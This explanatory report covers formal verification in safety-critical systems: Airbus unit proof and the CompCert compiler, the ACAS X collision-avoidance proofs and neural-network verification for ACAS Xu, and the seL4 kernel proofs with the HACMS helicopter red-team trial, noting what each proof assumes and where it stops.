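Under DO-178B, Airbus had to negotiate with the certification authorities to use unit proof as an alternative means of compliance. DO-178C, issued in late 2011, made this easier. Its supplement DO-333 sets out when a proof can replace a test. The standard's design assurance levels run from A, for the most critical software, to E.

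Developers who test their code must measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests ran. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. These measurements are meant to reveal gaps in the tests, gaps in the requirements, and code that isn't needed to meet any requirement. A proof doesn't run the code, so developers can't measure its coverage this way, and DO-333 requires four other activities instead.

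First, developers must show that they have verified every requirement completely and justified every assumption behind the proofs. At Airbus, other tools justify some of these assumptions. Astrée confirms that pointers are valid and that arithmetic cannot overflow, and Fluctuat shows that rounding errors are small enough for the prover to treat machine numbers as exact. In 2018, people still had to check some preconditions in reviews.

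The requirements must also be complete. If the designer of the transfer function had left out the case where both bits are off, the proof would have succeeded whatever the function returned in that case. The tool can detect a missing case because it checks that the contract covers every possible starting state. A person then checks that the contract gives a value for every output.

A third activity is checking for unintended data flow. The transfer function could give correct answers and still change a variable that belongs to another part of the program. To catch this, the tool extracts the inputs and outputs from the C code, and an engineer compares them with the design.

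The last activity is to find extraneous code, including code that can never run. DO-333 requires a review or a non-formal analysis for this, because no tool can find every instance without raising too many false alarms to be useful. At Airbus, someone other than the programmer reads the source code to look for unreachable parts.

The authorities also need a reason to trust the tools. To qualify Caveat, aiT and StackAnalyzer, Airbus ran each on a set of representative cases and checked that it gave the expected results, so the evidence for trusting the prover itself came from tests. Qualification applies only to particular options and a particular type of machine, so Airbus automated these tests and repeats them when either changes. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on a newer model checker of that name, warns that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need qualifying again,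 and that turning a proof into certification evidence still takes considerable expert effort.

### From C code to the binary

Unlike unit tests on the executable, a proof about C code cannot reveal compiler errors. To show that its proofs also held for the binary, Airbus originally analysed the compiler's output. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (2012) explains that the company left optimisation off so that the compiler would produce predictable patterns of machine instructions, although this made the code slower.

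CompCert, a C compiler developed under Xavier Leroy at the French research institute Inria, offers a different solution. Its developers proved that the code it generates behaves exactly as the source program prescribes. CompCert translates a program in a series of passes, each with its own input and output language. The developers defined mathematically what programs in each language do, then proved that every pass preserves the program's behaviour. If a pass replaces a multiplication by 8 with a faster bit shift, for example, the proof must establish that the results agree for every number. Together, the proofs cover the whole chain of passes, so Airbus can turn optimisation on without losing the link between source and binary.

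CompCert's theorem applies only if the C program has no undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) explains how the tools support one another. Astrée shows that the source code is free of such errors, Frama-C shows that functions meet their contracts, and CompCert ensures that both results also hold for the binary. If Astrée wrongly reports that the code is free of these errors, the results from Frama-C and CompCert may not hold.

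CompCert's proof covers the translation from C to assembly code. A separate tool, Valex, compares the final executable with that assembly code, as AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* explains. Parts of the compiler's front end have no proof, and CompCert's developers have had to fix faults there. Users can limit their reliance on unproven parts. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) reports that the platform's developers, who build control systems for nuclear plants, strictly avoid CompCert extensions that lack a correctness proof.

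Getting official credit for this took a long time. Airbus was considering verified compilers by 2009 and was moving CompCert into operational projects in 2018. In March 2026 CompCert's developers announced that the compiler had qualified for a new computer on two regional turboprops, the ATR 42 and 72. This was the first time developers of critical avionics software could claim credit under DO-178C for using a particular compiler. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, did the work with guidance from Airbus, and the announcement calls it a "huge effort". AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) says proofs about source code can now replace some tests of the object code.

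### What Airbus saved

Nobody outside Airbus can say how much money unit proof has saved. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus expert, write that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, particularly because engineers can rerun proofs when the code changes, but they give no figure. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites typical savings of 30–50% from industry surveys, but notes that Airbus has released no financial estimates.

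Airbus published a target of cutting the cost of design and unit verification by 75% with a new process in which engineers write all designs in formal languages and tools generate most of the rest. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues acknowledged that they had not reached this target and had no definite productivity measurements, but they were "very confident" of a 50% gain on the first two projects. Their evidence was mostly about automation. In the driver that contains the transfer function, tools had generated 78% of the design, code and verification data. The team expected unit proof to cover about 90% of the code, and about 90% of the proofs to be automatic once engineers had supplied the loop invariants.

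*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest figures on scale. After two years, about 60 developers were using the new process on three products containing 3,315 C functions. They had proved 98.5% of these functions and tested the other 50 or so. About 10% of the functions needed hand-written loop invariants, and 2.3% needed an engineer to finish a proof interactively. The products also contained 230 assembly routines, which unit proof cannot handle, so proofs covered about 92% of all routines. By then Airbus had made the process mandatory for new avionics software that it develops itself, and every developer took a 12-day course before starting.

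These figures show that ordinary developers can prove most of the functions in a real product, provided that the company has spent years on tools and controls how they write code. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) had claimed only that unit proof was competitive for "a certain category of software". The percentages don't show whether the contracts were good. According to the 2019 talk, developers sometimes wrote the code before the contract, so the contract might simply repeat the code's mistakes, which was also RATP's worry about the specifications for SACEM. Airbus planned stricter process checks and better checklists for reviewers.

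## ACAS X: proving that aircraft stay apart for a limited time

The proofs for line 14 and Airbus's flight software were about code. Whether two aircraft collide also depends on how they move and what their pilots do, so a proof that they stay apart needs a mathematical model of both. Researchers built such a model for ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing for airliners.

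ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, which the FAA started developing in the 1970s. TCAS has prevented many collisions, but two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002 after their pilots received conflicting advice from TCAS and air traffic control. When another aircraft (the "intruder") comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot of its own aircraft (the "ownship") to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. It never advises a turn. It has 16 advisories, including "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", and can change its advice every second.

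The advice comes from a very large table. The designers estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn. They set a large penalty for a near mid-air collision (coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically) and a small one for disturbing the pilot. A computer then calculated which advice had the best expected result in each situation. In flight, ACAS X looks up the nearest entries and interpolates between them.

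Optimisation of this kind gives good advice on average, but it does not guarantee that any particular advisory is safe, and an engineer cannot check the table by reading it. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) suggests that its method could also apply to machine-learning systems, which have the same problem.

### The model and the safe region

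Jeannin and colleagues worked out the situations in which each advisory is safe. They then proved their answer correct and compared it with the table.

The model is a hybrid system, which combines discrete events, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion described by differential equations. In the model, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. The ownship does not turn either, but its pilot can change its vertical speed. ACAS X has exact measurements of both aircraft's positions and velocities. After an advisory, the pilot has a limited time to react, usually five seconds, and must then accelerate towards the advised vertical speed at a quarter of g or more.

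These assumptions let the team treat every encounter as head-on. Seen from the ownship, the intruder moves horizontally along a straight line. If that line passes 300 ft to one side, then by Pythagoras's theorem the intruder is within 500 ft only while it is less than 400 ft from the point on the line closest to the ownship. The encounter is therefore equivalent to a head-on one with a limit of 400 ft instead of 500.

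The model repeats three steps any number of times. ACAS X keeps its current advisory or issues a new one that passes a safety check. The pilot chooses any vertical acceleration that complies with the advisory. Both aircraft then fly on for any length of time.

The safety check asks whether the intruder is in the advisory's "safe region". For an advisory to climb, the condition is:

```
at every future time t, either
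    the horizontal distance is more than 500 ft, or
    the intruder is more than 100 ft below the ownship's
    lowest possible height at time t
```

The aircraft follows its lowest possible path when the pilot does the minimum that the advisory requires. A pilot who climbs harder will be higher, so the check needs to consider only the lowest path. For advisories to descend or not to climb, the check uses the highest possible path and requires the intruder to be above it.

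By the theorem, if the encounter starts in a safe region and every new advisory passes the check, no near collision ever happens in the model. The team proved it with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. As with a program loop, the proof needs an invariant, and the safe region provides it. If the intruder is in the region and the pilot complies, the intruder is still there after the next pass through the three steps.

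A computer cannot check every future moment individually. The team therefore wrote a second version of the condition, consisting of a few inequalities about current positions and speeds, and proved that the two versions are equivalent. The first version made the safety proof easier, but comparing the table with the condition required the second. Transferring the safety theorem from one to the other took more than 200 tedious proof steps. In *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, Prebet and Platzer (2026) reduced this to 16 with a logic for replacing part of a model while keeping the rest of its proof.

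### One encounter in numbers

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the table's advice causes a near collision. Two aircraft are flying head-on, 4,000 ft apart, and closing at 200 ft per second. The ownship is climbing at 33 ft per second. The intruder is 600 ft higher and descending at 25 ft per second.

The two aircraft will be within 500 ft horizontally from 17.5 to 22.5 seconds after the start. If neither changes course, the ownship climbs past the intruder's height after about 10 seconds, while they are still almost 2,000 ft apart. But ACAS X advises "do not climb". A pilot who immediately slows the climb at a quarter of gravity levels off after 4 seconds, having gained 68 ft. By 17.5 seconds the intruder has come down to 162.5 ft above the ownship's starting height, so it is only 95 ft above the ownship.

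The advisory "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" would have been safe. The ownship is already climbing faster than that, so the slowest climb the advisory allows is 25 ft per second. At that rate, the ownship is at 25 ft/s × 17.5 s = 437.5 ft when the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally, and the vertical gap then widens. The model can also include a three-second reaction time, during which the pilot may accelerate the wrong way at up to a third of gravity. The advisory is still safe with this delay included.

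| Advice | Ownship's height gain after 17.5 seconds | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no change of course | 578 ft | 415 ft |
| Do not climb | 68 ft | 95 ft |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | at least 438 ft | at least 275 ft |
| The same, after a three-second delay | at least 377 ft | at least 214 ft |

### Safe for ever, or safe for now

In this encounter, "Do not climb" is a bad advisory only if the pilot keeps following it, because the aircraft are too far apart horizontally for a near collision during the first 17.5 seconds. The advisory therefore passes a check that covers only the next 10 seconds.

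ACAS X's designers told the researchers that the original check was too strict, because the system often starts with mild advice to avoid disturbing pilots and strengthens it only if the danger remains. The 2016 paper therefore added a version of the check with a time horizon. The proof's invariant also had to change to count down the remaining time, since a ten-second guarantee has only six seconds left after four have passed.

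Jeannin and colleagues consider it inherently unsafe to rely on such a guarantee alone, since the aircraft could be one second from a collision when the guarantee ends. They use it as part of a stronger condition. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe for all time, or if it is safe up to the horizon and ACAS X can then issue another advisory that makes the encounter safe.

Suppose that in the example ACAS X changes its advice after 10 seconds to "descend at 1,500 ft/min or more". A pilot who reacts immediately will pass at least 243 ft below the intruder, so "do not climb" was safeable. The new advice must come within about 15.7 seconds to work, or three seconds earlier if the pilot flies level for three seconds before reacting. An AI agent with permission to act for an hour would likewise have to begin any safe shutdown before the hour was over.

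The theorem for safeable advisories rules out a near collision as long as each new advisory is safeable, but Jeannin and colleagues had not formally proved that ACAS X would always have another safeable advisory to issue when the previous one expired.

### Comparing the proof with the table

In their first comparison, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked about 4.5 million head-on situations from a 2014 version of the table. They later checked a newer version at every point where it stores scores, which took about eight days on ten 48-core computers.

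| Table and check | Points checked | Unsafe advice, safe alternative available | No safe advisory available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 version, safe for all time | 4.5 million | 32,782 | 11,524 |
| Later version, safe for all time | about 196 billion | 14.8–15.5 billion | 10.4–13.5 billion |
| Later version, safeable | 648 billion | 32–899 million | 11.0–14.2 billion |

The ranges reflect different assumptions about the pilot's reaction time and acceleration. In the last column, the aircraft are typically so close that no advisory passes the check.

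The 2015 paper reports that 2.3% of 648,591,384,375 points failed the first check with a three-second reaction time, and 2.4% failed it with no reaction time. The other 97.7% include points where no advisory would have helped, so not all of them were safe. The 2016 paper reports nearly the same number of failures but says that this check covered only the roughly 196 billion points where the system had previously given no advice. On that basis, the failure rate is nearly 8%. The failure rate for safeable advisories is at most 0.14%.

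Many failures of the first check reflect the designers' choice to start with mild advice, but others were mistakes. In an encounter similar to the one above, the team traced the bad advice mainly to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers then began improving. In a failure of the safeable check, the table's advisory for a descending pilot was to maintain the descent while an intruder descended from above at 3,000 ft/min. The strongest descent advisory in ACAS X is 2,500 ft/min, so later advice could not get the ownship out of the way. An advisory to climb would have avoided the near collision.

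Some failures are not dangerous, because the checks are deliberately cautious and reject some safe advisories. The developers used the failures as stress tests for the complete system, which resolved many of them with later advisories. The developers had also found the "do not climb" problem independently, by simulation.

The comparison was a test, and Jeannin and colleagues say that it does not verify ACAS X because it covers only the stored points. The system interpolates between those points and can choose an advisory that is not the best at any of the surrounding ones. The comparison also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground or when the other aircraft also has a collision avoidance system. The theorem applies to idealised aircraft with perfect sensors and a pilot who follows the advice. It does not cover cases where the intruder turns or the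 pilot ignores the advice.

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) removed one of these assumptions by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. They proved that, under certain conditions, the ownship can avoid a collision whatever the intruder does within set limits. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft.

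Jeannin and colleagues also discussed using the safe regions in flight, where a small program could check each advisory before the pilot receives it and replace any that failed. The table would then need no proof, just as the AI assistant needs no proof when a proven function checks its payments. The guarantee would still depend on the model of how aircraft and pilots behave.

### ACAS Xu: replacing the table with neural networks

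ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table took up several gigabytes, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that such networks need a thousandth of the storage and perform about as well in simulation.

The experimental system used 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine ranges of time until the aircraft would be at the same height. Each network was tiny compared with a language model, with 300 neurons. Its five inputs described the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs were scores for a weak or strong turn left or right and for "clear of conflict", which means doing nothing. The system chose the advisory with the lowest score.

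*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could prove properties of these networks, which were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. A neuron is therefore "on" or "off", and 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of these states.

A network with two neurons shows how the solver avoids trying them all. Suppose the input *x* lies between −1 and 1, one neuron computes *a* = max(0, *x*), the other computes *b* = max(0, −*x*), and the output is *a* + *b*. The solver has to prove that the output never exceeds 1. A simple range analysis shows only that *a* and *b* are each at most 1, and therefore that the output is at most 2.

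Reluplex looks for a counterexample. It lets a neuron's input and output be inconsistent temporarily, then repairs them (*Conv-Reluplex*, 2026). It might begin with *x* = 0.5, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.6, which gives an output of 1.1. But *b* should be 0 when *x* is positive, and repairing it lowers the output to 0.5, which is no longer a counterexample. If repairs keep failing, the solver splits the problem into cases. Here, the output is *x* when *x* is positive and −*x* otherwise, so it never exceeds 1 and the property is proven. On a real network, the solver often needs to split only some of the neurons.

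The original researchers checked ten properties. One requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. More precisely, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score for any input within certain ranges. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses these properties as a benchmark, with 186 problems and a limit of 116 seconds for each.

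Some newer tools calculate the probability that a network violates a property instead of proving that it never does. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds on this probability for the ACAS Xu networks. The result depends on how likely each input is, so it would provide little assurance against an adversary who can choose the inputs.

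### From one answer to a whole flight

A network that always advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead could still cause a collision. It might advise a left turn one second and a right turn the next, so that the aircraft hardly changes course. The property covers only a single output, but safety depends on a series of outputs and on how the aircraft responds to each. Researchers call a proof about the network alone "open-loop" and a proof about the network and the aircraft together "closed-loop".

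*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) gave closed-loop proofs for two simplified, open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. It also found the range of accelerations and turn rates for which they remained safe.

The ACAS Xu prototype did worse. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) started from every possible near collision and worked backwards one second at a time to find which earlier positions and advisories could have led to it. They rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid, so each step only required running the prototype's neural networks on a finite number of inputs. If a chain of steps led back to two aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system is not yet active, then the networks could steer the aircraft from a safe start into a near collision.

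They found such chains and refined the grid until they found collisions that occurred with the original networks, without any rounding. The collisions occurred even though the analysis assumed that sensors were perfect, the ownship followed every advisory instantly and the intruder flew straight. The networks' open-loop proofs had not revealed these collisions.

Closed-loop proofs often cover only a few seconds of operation. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) showed how to remove the time limit by reusing hybrid-system proofs like the one for ACAS X. That proof shows that any controller is safe if it always chooses an advisory that passes the check, so it is enough to prove that the network does this in every situation the invariant covers. This property, like the original ten, concerns a single output, but it implies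 safety for all time, which they did not. For networks that advise climbs and descents, the team proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and listed all the unsafe regions in others.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applied the same approach to a neural network that drives a car along a straight highway. It proved a general controller safe for any choice of the model's parameters and derived the conditions a network would have to meet.

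Two papers from 2026 use the lookup table directly. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes "Safety Nets", in which engineers divide the possible situations into boxes and use a verifier to check whether the network agrees with the table throughout each box. The system can use the network where they agree, which can save storage, and keep the table for the rest. A network that passes this check will also reproduce any bad advice in the table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) uses no network and compresses the table into a graph of yes-or-no questions. A computer can check properties of this graph exactly, including those that relate several inputs to one another, such as "the intruder is behind and slower".

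### When rounding breaks a proof

Most network verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers round. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more bit than the format can store. If the computer does the subtraction first, it gets the right answer, 1. A network adds up many numbers, and the order can vary between machines. The resulting errors are usually tiny, but when two advisories have almost the same score, they can change which one the system selects.

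Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make proofs false in practice. They searched for inputs that broke the guarantee for a network that had been verified as robust, meaning that small changes to an input would not change its answer. They also built networks that made another kind of verifier give wrong results. The error can also come from the verifier's calculations, since many verifiers, including Reluplex, use floating-point arithmetic for speed.

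Airbus dealt with a similar problem by using Fluctuat to bound rounding errors in its flight software. Some network verifiers now include such bounds. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a tool that assumes worst-case rounding at every step, although users can turn this off to save time. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) also accounts for every possible order of addition, which doubles the memory needed and more than doubles the number of calculations.

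*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that existing verifiers still give guarantees about an ideal network with unlimited precision rather than the one that people deploy. A safety case that relies on such a proof would need to list the number format and hardware among its assumptions.

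## seL4 and the Little Bird helicopter: isolating software that nobody has verified

A small proven program can check the output of a large unproven one, as in the payment example and the proposal to check ACAS X's advisories in flight. This works only if the large program cannot tamper with the small one or bypass it. When both run on the same computer, the operating system's kernel has to prevent this. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished a proof about a kernel called seL4, and a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, later put that kernel into a helicopter and had professional hackers attack it.

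### What a kernel controls

A processor runs the kernel in a privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware, and runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode. When an ordinary program uses a memory address, the processor looks it up in a table that the kernel fills in. If a page of memory isn't in the program's table, the program can't read or write it. Only the kernel can change these tables, so one fault in the kernel can remove the protection of every program at once.

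Heiser (2026) estimates in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems, with tens of millions of lines of code, contain thousands of faults. seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 lines. It leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs.

Programs on seL4 can affect one another only through capabilities, each of which combines a reference to an object with certain rights over it. Suppose the AI assistant, the payment function and a program that talks to the bank run as three separate components. The assistant has a capability to send messages to the payment function, and the payment function has one to send messages to the bank program. Only the bank program has the password and can use the network card. Provided the kernel works, the assistant cannot contact the bank program directly, because it has no capability for it.

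A proof about the kernel can therefore limit what the assistant's software does without anyone examining that software. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) places no restrictions on what the programs in its model do, so its theorem also holds for buggy and malicious programs.

### Four theorems

Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows, a property called functional correctness. They used refinement, as Matra did on line 14, but wrote the C by hand and then proved that it matched a detailed design. They worked in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a person guides the argument and the computer checks every step. The theorem implies that no program can make the kernel crash or loop forever.

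Most of the effort went into more than 150 invariants, several of which concern reusing memory. A program could forge one of the kernel's own records if the kernel gave it the memory that had held the record while a capability for that record still existed. To prevent this, the kernel keeps a tree showing which capability came from which. Before reusing a block of memory, it checks that the block's capability has no descendants. The check is a single comparison, but the team needed a chain of invariants to prove that it rules out every leftover reference in the system.

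Testing and student projects had found 16 faults in the C code before its verification started in earnest, and verification found another 144. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the design, but a lot could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

As with the payment function, the specification could leave out something people wanted. The researchers therefore also proved that the specification has particular security properties, which means the code has them too.

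One of these is integrity, which means that a component can change only what the access policy permits. In the example, the assistant can change its own memory and put a message in the payment function's buffer, but it cannot raise the £100 limit stored in the payment function's memory. A companion theorem shows that no component can gain more authority than the policy gives it.

Confidentiality means that a component cannot learn about another without permission. If the bank program may reply to the payment function, and the payment function may reply to the assistant, then the assistant can learn about the bank program only what the payment function passes on. The confidentiality theorem needs a stricter set-up than the integrity theorem, with components grouped into domains that take turns on the processor according to a timetable. Developers used to have to fix that timetable for the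 system's whole life. In June 2026, Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 proofs, announced a proven version that can switch between timetables (Proofcraft, 2026).

The last theorem, binary correctness, connects the C code to the machine code. The seL4 team compiles the kernel with GCC, an ordinary compiler, and a separate tool proves that each binary behaves as the C code prescribes. CompCert's developers instead proved a compiler correct once. The seL4 tool relies on automatic solvers outside Isabelle/HOL, so the result is not strictly a single theorem from specification to binary, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

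Not every theorem holds for every version of the kernel. seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* and Proofcraft's announcements together give this picture for late 2026:

| Version | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2021 |
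| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since 2025 | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit Intel | Yes | No | No | No |
| Real-time version on RISC-V | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No | No |

The first row applies to a version of seL4 that cannot host virtual machines. The 32-bit Arm version that can host them has a proof of functional correctness only.

### Eleven, twenty or twenty-five person-years

Published figures for the effort spent on seL4 differ because they count different things. The original proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into the proof about seL4 itself and about 9 into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took another 2.2. Heiser's 2026 article gives only the 11. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives 25 for everything, including design and documentation. Slides by Heiser (2009) list 12 for the kernel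 proof, 10 for the tools and 2 for the design.

Accounts also differ on the size of the verified code. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, but 1,200 of them were unverified startup code, which leaves 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long, and by 2026 the collection of proofs had grown to more than a million lines.

Klein and colleagues expected verifying a similar kernel to take 6 person-years now that the tools existed. Including design, the total was 8 person-years, twice their estimate for building such a kernel conventionally. These figures predate language models that write proofs, such as those Anthropic described in October 2026.

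The work needed to change the kernel varied widely. One new system call, which combined a few existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. Adding interrupts and memory tables took several months of programming and then 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof, because every operation in the kernel had to preserve the new invariants. According to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would take a hundred times as much work. This is a strong reason to keep drivers and file systems out of the kernel.

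### What the proofs take for granted

In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, 600 lines of assembly code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware were correct. Proofs that the compiled binary is correct have since made it unnecessary to assume this of the compiler on two types of processor. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the other assumptions and discusses two less obvious ones.

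Some devices can write to memory directly, without going through the kernel's tables. A faulty driver could make a network card overwrite the kernel itself. seL4's proofs assume that no such device is present or that none misbehaves, so the drivers for these devices need proofs of their own. Some computers have hardware that restricts where a device can write, but none of the verified versions of seL4 takes it into account.

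The second affects only confidentiality. Suppose the assistant fills the processor's cache (a small, fast memory) with its own data, and the bank program then runs and pushes some of that data out. When the assistant runs again, it times its own reads, and the slow ones reveal which parts of the cache the bank program used. An attacker can sometimes work out a password or key from this. The assistant never reads forbidden memory, so the theorem doesn't cover the attack. Researchers have designed defences, but *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) still describes the next steps towards proving that they work.

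The proofs also cover only one processor core. Proofcraft is extending them to a design where each core runs its own copy of the kernel.

Functional correctness doesn't guarantee that the kernel responds in time, either. Researchers calculated worst-case execution times for an early Arm processor, but the analysis went out of date when Arm stopped publishing how long each instruction takes. They recently redid it for RISC-V processors with open-source designs.

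seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the kernel's verified code in more than 15 years, though the maintainers have found small defects in every class of unverified code. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) corrected faults in cache maintenance and in switching between programs. These faults also affected some verified versions, because the proofs assume this code is correct. For the next release, the maintainers audited code that the proofs don't cover, and seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues.

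### The Little Bird

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself but carries a safety pilot during tests, was one of the vehicles in DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). At the start of the programme, a team of professional testers attacked the helicopter's original software. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that they broke in within an hour and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

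The helicopter had two computers. The flight computer controlled the aircraft, and the mission computer communicated with the ground station and ran the camera. The mission software was a single program of 87,000 lines on Linux, so an attacker who got in through the camera could reach everything else on that computer.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a simplified version of how Boeing's engineers rebuilt it. They first put the whole program, with Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, because everything was still in one compartment. They then split the software into several compartments with narrow channels between them, and rewrote the critical parts as small programs that ran directly on seL4. The result was a mixture:

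| Part | How engineers built it | What supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer's kernel | seL4 | Proofs |
| Ground communications, encryption and mission management | Ivory, a restricted programming language | Guaranteed memory safety, but no proof of correct behaviour |
| Network software | Ordinary C | Careful programming, and encryption of the messages it carried |
| Camera software | Linux in a virtual machine | Nothing, since the engineers expected it to have vulnerabilities |
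| Flight computer's operating system | VxWorks, a commercial product | No proof, but no direct contact with the outside world |

The researchers also analysed a model of the whole architecture. One tool proved that, if each component met its contract, the helicopter would not carry out commands from a ground station that lacked the necessary authority. Another tool built an assurance case, much like a safety case, directly from the model. To support the claim that the helicopter executes only unmodified commands from the ground station, the assurance case needed one argument about the encryption and another about the route each command takes after decryption. The tool traced that route through the model, so if an engineer later added a connection that bypassed decryption, the argument would fail the next time the tool ran. Safety cases for AI systems that change often could use the same technique.

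The testers had all the design documents, source code and binaries. For the final trial they also had full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already broken into it. In February 2017 the helicopter flew over Arizona with the safety pilot on board while the camera software and an infected maintenance device attacked it. The attacks took over some subsystems but did not affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls. The testers wrote in their final report that the HACMS vehicles had withstood "most forms of attack" and that they had found no failures of isolation in the verified components.

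The good result is more convincing because the attackers had this much access. But Boeing had changed the kernel, the layout, the programming language and the authentication of commands, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. An unverified microkernel with the same layout might have survived the same attacks. The requirements also left out radio jamming and attackers who had stolen an authorised operator's identity.

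It is also unclear how many of the theorems applied to the kernel that flew. The original mission computer had an x86 processor, but in 2018 the only up-to-date proofs were for 32-bit Arm. Even on Arm, the version that could host a virtual machine had a proof of functional correctness but not of integrity.

### Which influence is possible, and which is harmless

If a system meets the assumptions, the isolation theorems establish which components can influence which. Engineers can draw an arrow for each permitted channel, and one component can affect another only if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. In a simplified Little Bird, one arrow runs from the camera to the mission manager and another from the mission manager to the flight computer, so the camera can affect the flight only through the mission manager. The engineers can concentrate on that program and leave the camera's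 Linux system unexamined.

The diagram has to match the running system. A system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong capability can allow a connection that the diagram doesn't show. The HACMS researchers used a tool that generates the configuration from the diagram, along with a proof that both contain the same connections. The proof that the system starts up in this configuration covered a model of the start-up program, not its code.

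Isolation theorems do not show that permitted messages are harmless. The camera software can send the mission manager a false position in the correct format. The mission manager checks the data it receives, but Ivory guarantees only that these checks won't corrupt memory, not that they will catch the error. Similarly, the assistant cannot change the payment limit, but it can request a £99 payment to the wrong supplier, and the kernel will deliver the request.

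*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the method becomes less useful when safety depends on many or large trusted components. While a camera needs only one narrow channel, an AI agent that reads email, runs code and spends money needs many, and somebody has to work out what the agent could do with each one.

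## What made these proofs possible, and where verified software still failed

The metro, the flight software, the collision avoidance system and the kernel differ in almost everything except that somebody proved something about them.

| | Line 14 | Airbus | ACAS X | seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Code matches its B specification | Functions meet their contracts; no run-time errors | No near collision if each advisory passes a check | Code matches its specification; programs stay isolated |
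| Size | 86,000 lines of Ada | 3,315 C functions in three products | A model of two aircraft, compared with a table at up to 648 billion points | 7,500 lines of C |
| Effort | 7.1 person-months of interactive proof | No total published | Eight days on ten 48-core computers for one table comparison | 11 person-years, plus 9 for reusable tools |
| Trusted base | Translators, compiler, hardware, track data | Proof tools, descriptions of the hardware, parts of the compiler | Sensors, pilots, the model of flight | Start-up code, assembly code, cache management, hardware |
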